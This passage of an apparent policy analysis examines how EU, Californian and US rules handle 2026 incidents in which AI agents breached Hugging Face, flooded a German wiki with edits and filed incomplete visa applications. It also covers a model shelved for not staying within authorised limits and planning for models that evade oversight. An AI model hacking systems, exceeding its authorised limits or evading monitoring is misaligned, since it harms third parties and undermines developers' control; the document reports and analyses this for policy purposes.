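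California's SB 53 has almost the opposite gap. It covers models that a company uses only internally, and it requires large developers to plan for a model that evades their oversight. But loss of control is a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. Deception by a model is reportable only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face breach, which began during a hacking test, so OpenAI could argue that the law didn't require it to report the breach.

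### The Commission's first four months of enforcement

The Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, 20 days after Hugging Face cut off the agents' access. Companies had already begun to cooperate. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their incidents before telling the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

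On 29 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One set, about safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring, went to developers the Commission has not named. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Arab48, however, reports that the replies from more than 30 companies were about safety and security. If Mondaq is right, the Commission may be questioning far fewer developers about security than Arab48's report suggests.

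By mid-October the AI Office was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about their breaches. Euronews called this the first enforcement test of the EU's AI rules in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), and Constantin described it as an investigation in *AI must remain under human direction* (2026). At that point the Commission had only asked for information and had not found a violation or imposed a penalty. If the answers are inadequate, it can evaluate a model itself.

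It is still unclear which incidents developers must report. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's turned DseWiki, a German site for software developers, into a message board. Researchers attributed 14,666 edits to 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI sent the Commission an incident report, but the Commission wouldn't say when the report arrived. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems, and the law isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before developers have to report it.

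The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. DLA Piper (2025) reports that the industry has widely criticised the definition's vague terms. Unwanted edits to a wiki don't obviously meet the definition, yet OpenAI reported them. Outsiders can therefore infer little about how serious an incident was from the absence of a report.

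Victims also have limited ways to complain. The AI Office's online complaints tool does not cover the duties of general-purpose model developers, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Companies that build products on a model can complain about its developer through a separate channel, and people who work with the developer can report it anonymously. The people who run DseWiki can use neither channel unless they also build on the model. Many of the third parties whom developers have the least commercial reason to protect are therefore left out.

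### Washington's accord and Congress's bills

The US federal government has relied mostly on promises. In June President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for examining leading models before release. On 29 September six technology companies signed a one-page accord with him, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies agreed to use internal controls that prevent models from hacking and to have an internal team make sure the controls work.

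The companies agreed on dates for some of this on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They are to hire an outside auditor by 31 December and have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, so some auditors may start a month before the standards exist. Each company also chooses its own auditor, so it can look for a lenient one.

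Trump has also created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported the appointment on 4 October. The task force has 120 days to make recommendations, so they are due in February 2027. Under its reported charter, it will consider whether developers should be legally required to report breaches, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Clayton may also let the industry set up its own regulatory body, according to Daws's *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (2026).

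The task force hasn't waited for a statute. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that it told developers to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility". MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* describes an interview in which Clayton gave an example of this pressure. Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests between May and August, and Clayton said officials immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organisations patch their systems. A senior official can make such a demand much faster than a regulator can complete a case, but the official first has to learn of the incident, and a company may refuse if no law supports the demand.

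Congress is slower. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare three more ambitious proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The revised FRONTIER Act would rely on independent verifiers and set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before both internal use and release. It best addresses the gap in coverage of unreleased models, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, except for the commerce secretary's emergency power to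 halt a model, which would start almost immediately.

The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the July Hugging Face breach, would probably not have covered that breach. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing.

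The November elections made stronger laws more likely, but still not likely to pass soon. From January, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. If Trump vetoed a bill and every member voted, supporters would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support in both parties for compulsory rules on advanced models, but describes their scope and timing as uncertain.

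The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules* warns that many proposals may not become law before the 2028 election cycle, and predicts that state laws will remain the standard companies have to meet. It adds that House Democratic committee leaders have requested, but not required, that five developers report incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, a shorter deadline than any in the table above.

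### Promises to pause and actual pauses

Anthropic once promised to stop developing more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. It dropped that promise in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe.

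This is a reasonable argument against a long pause by one company. Short pauses set a developer back much less, and developers made several within months. In August OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic said it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again.

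These pauses show that companies can stop work when they are alarmed enough. But the pauses followed incidents or newly discovered dangers, and the companies decided what to stop and when to resume. OpenAI gave a better example of acting before harm occurs when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. But OpenAI ran the tests and made the decision itself, so a more reckless management could have released the model.

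### From a three-day attack to audits in 2028

Responses to the agents' attack on Hugging Face have taken far longer than the attack, which lasted three days and did much of its damage within 13 hours, according to The Next Web.

| Event | Date | Days after the attack ended |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were responsible | 20 July 2026 | 7 |
| The Commission gains the power to fine developers | 2 August 2026 | 20 |
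| OpenAI and METR publish their investigations | 26 August 2026 | 44 |
| The AI Office sends its first formal requests to developers | 29 August 2026 | 47 |
| Deadline for the accord's signatories to hire outside auditors | 31 December 2026 | 171 |
| New York's law takes effect | 1 January 2027 | 172 |
| Audits begin under Illinois's law | 2028 | At least 537 |

Faster reporting deadlines would help less than they seem to, because California's 15-day and New York's 72-hour limits start only when the company discovers the incident or has reason to suspect it.

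Both laws were also already in effect when the breach happened. SB 53 had been in force for six months, and Article 55 had applied to newly released models for almost a year. A better explanation than late legislation is that it was debatable whether the laws covered an unreleased model in a hacking test, and OpenAI had little reason to fear a penalty. The Commission couldn't yet impose fines, and California's are small.

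### The case for changing decisions in advance

Supporters of regulation can reply that a law doesn't have to work as fast as an attack, because it can influence decisions made long before one. A building code, for example, is meant to influence what a builder does months or years before a fire. OpenAI's most important decisions came well before the attack, when it connected a shared service to the internet and left some tests unmonitored. It might have decided differently if it had expected a heavy penalty.

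Penalties would have to be large enough to change what companies do. The EU's maximum for a large developer is 3 per cent of annual turnover, or about 11 days' revenue. If a company thinks it has a one-in-ten chance of paying that fine, the expected cost is about one day's revenue, so it may risk the fine rather than adopt a safeguard that delays a product by a month. California's maximum of $1 million is much lower. It is about 26 minutes' revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year, although the state could seek a penalty for each violation.

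A regulator may do more by restricting a product than by imposing a fine. Edwin Weijdema of the data company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects corrective orders to outnumber major fines in the first year, and that an order to stop using a system could hurt more than a fine. The Commission can require a developer to withdraw a model from the EU market. If a company earned a fifth of its revenue from one model in the EU, withdrawal would cost it more than the maximum fine after about 55 days. The threat of withdrawal is much weaker for a research model because it has no customers.

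Liability could work where withdrawal doesn't. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make developers liable if their AI systems caused harm by doing something that would be unlawful for a person to do, according to the National Law Review. SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions against third parties. Such laws would give developers the same incentive as the American banks Anderson describes. They wouldn't need to specify technical controls, and victims could sue without waiting for a regulator.

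Liability has limits too. The owners of a small wiki might lose too little to justify a lawsuit, and a small developer might be unable to pay for the damage from a large breach. Lawsuits can also take years, so the first developers to face one would have to guess how courts would apply the law.

### The case that rules become outdated

Lawmakers may also act in time but set the wrong requirements. The Kill Switch bill covers a system only if the computing used to train it cost more than $100 million and its operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. An unreleased model has no revenue, so the bill would not cover it, however capable it is. The cost test may also miss capable models as training becomes cheaper. If training costs halved each year, a $150 million model would meet the test this year, but an equally capable one trained next year would cost $75 million and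 fall below the threshold. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that policymakers keep updating such thresholds and, if necessary, replace the measurements they use.

Rules about monitoring could become outdated in the same way. A law requiring companies to use software that reads their agents' written reasoning would have been a sensible response to the July breach. But if developers then adopted designs that write down less, they could still comply even though the software would have much less to read. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, says in WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* that oversight is getting harder as models become more powerful.

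The EU puts lasting duties in the Act and the details in the Code of Practice, which is easier to revise. A developer that follows an outdated measure in the Code still has a legal duty to protect its model. Companies can revise their own policies even faster, but those policies are risky to rely on because a company can remove a commitment without anyone else's consent. Anthropic did so in February, when it removed its promise to pause after deciding that the promise no longer made sense.
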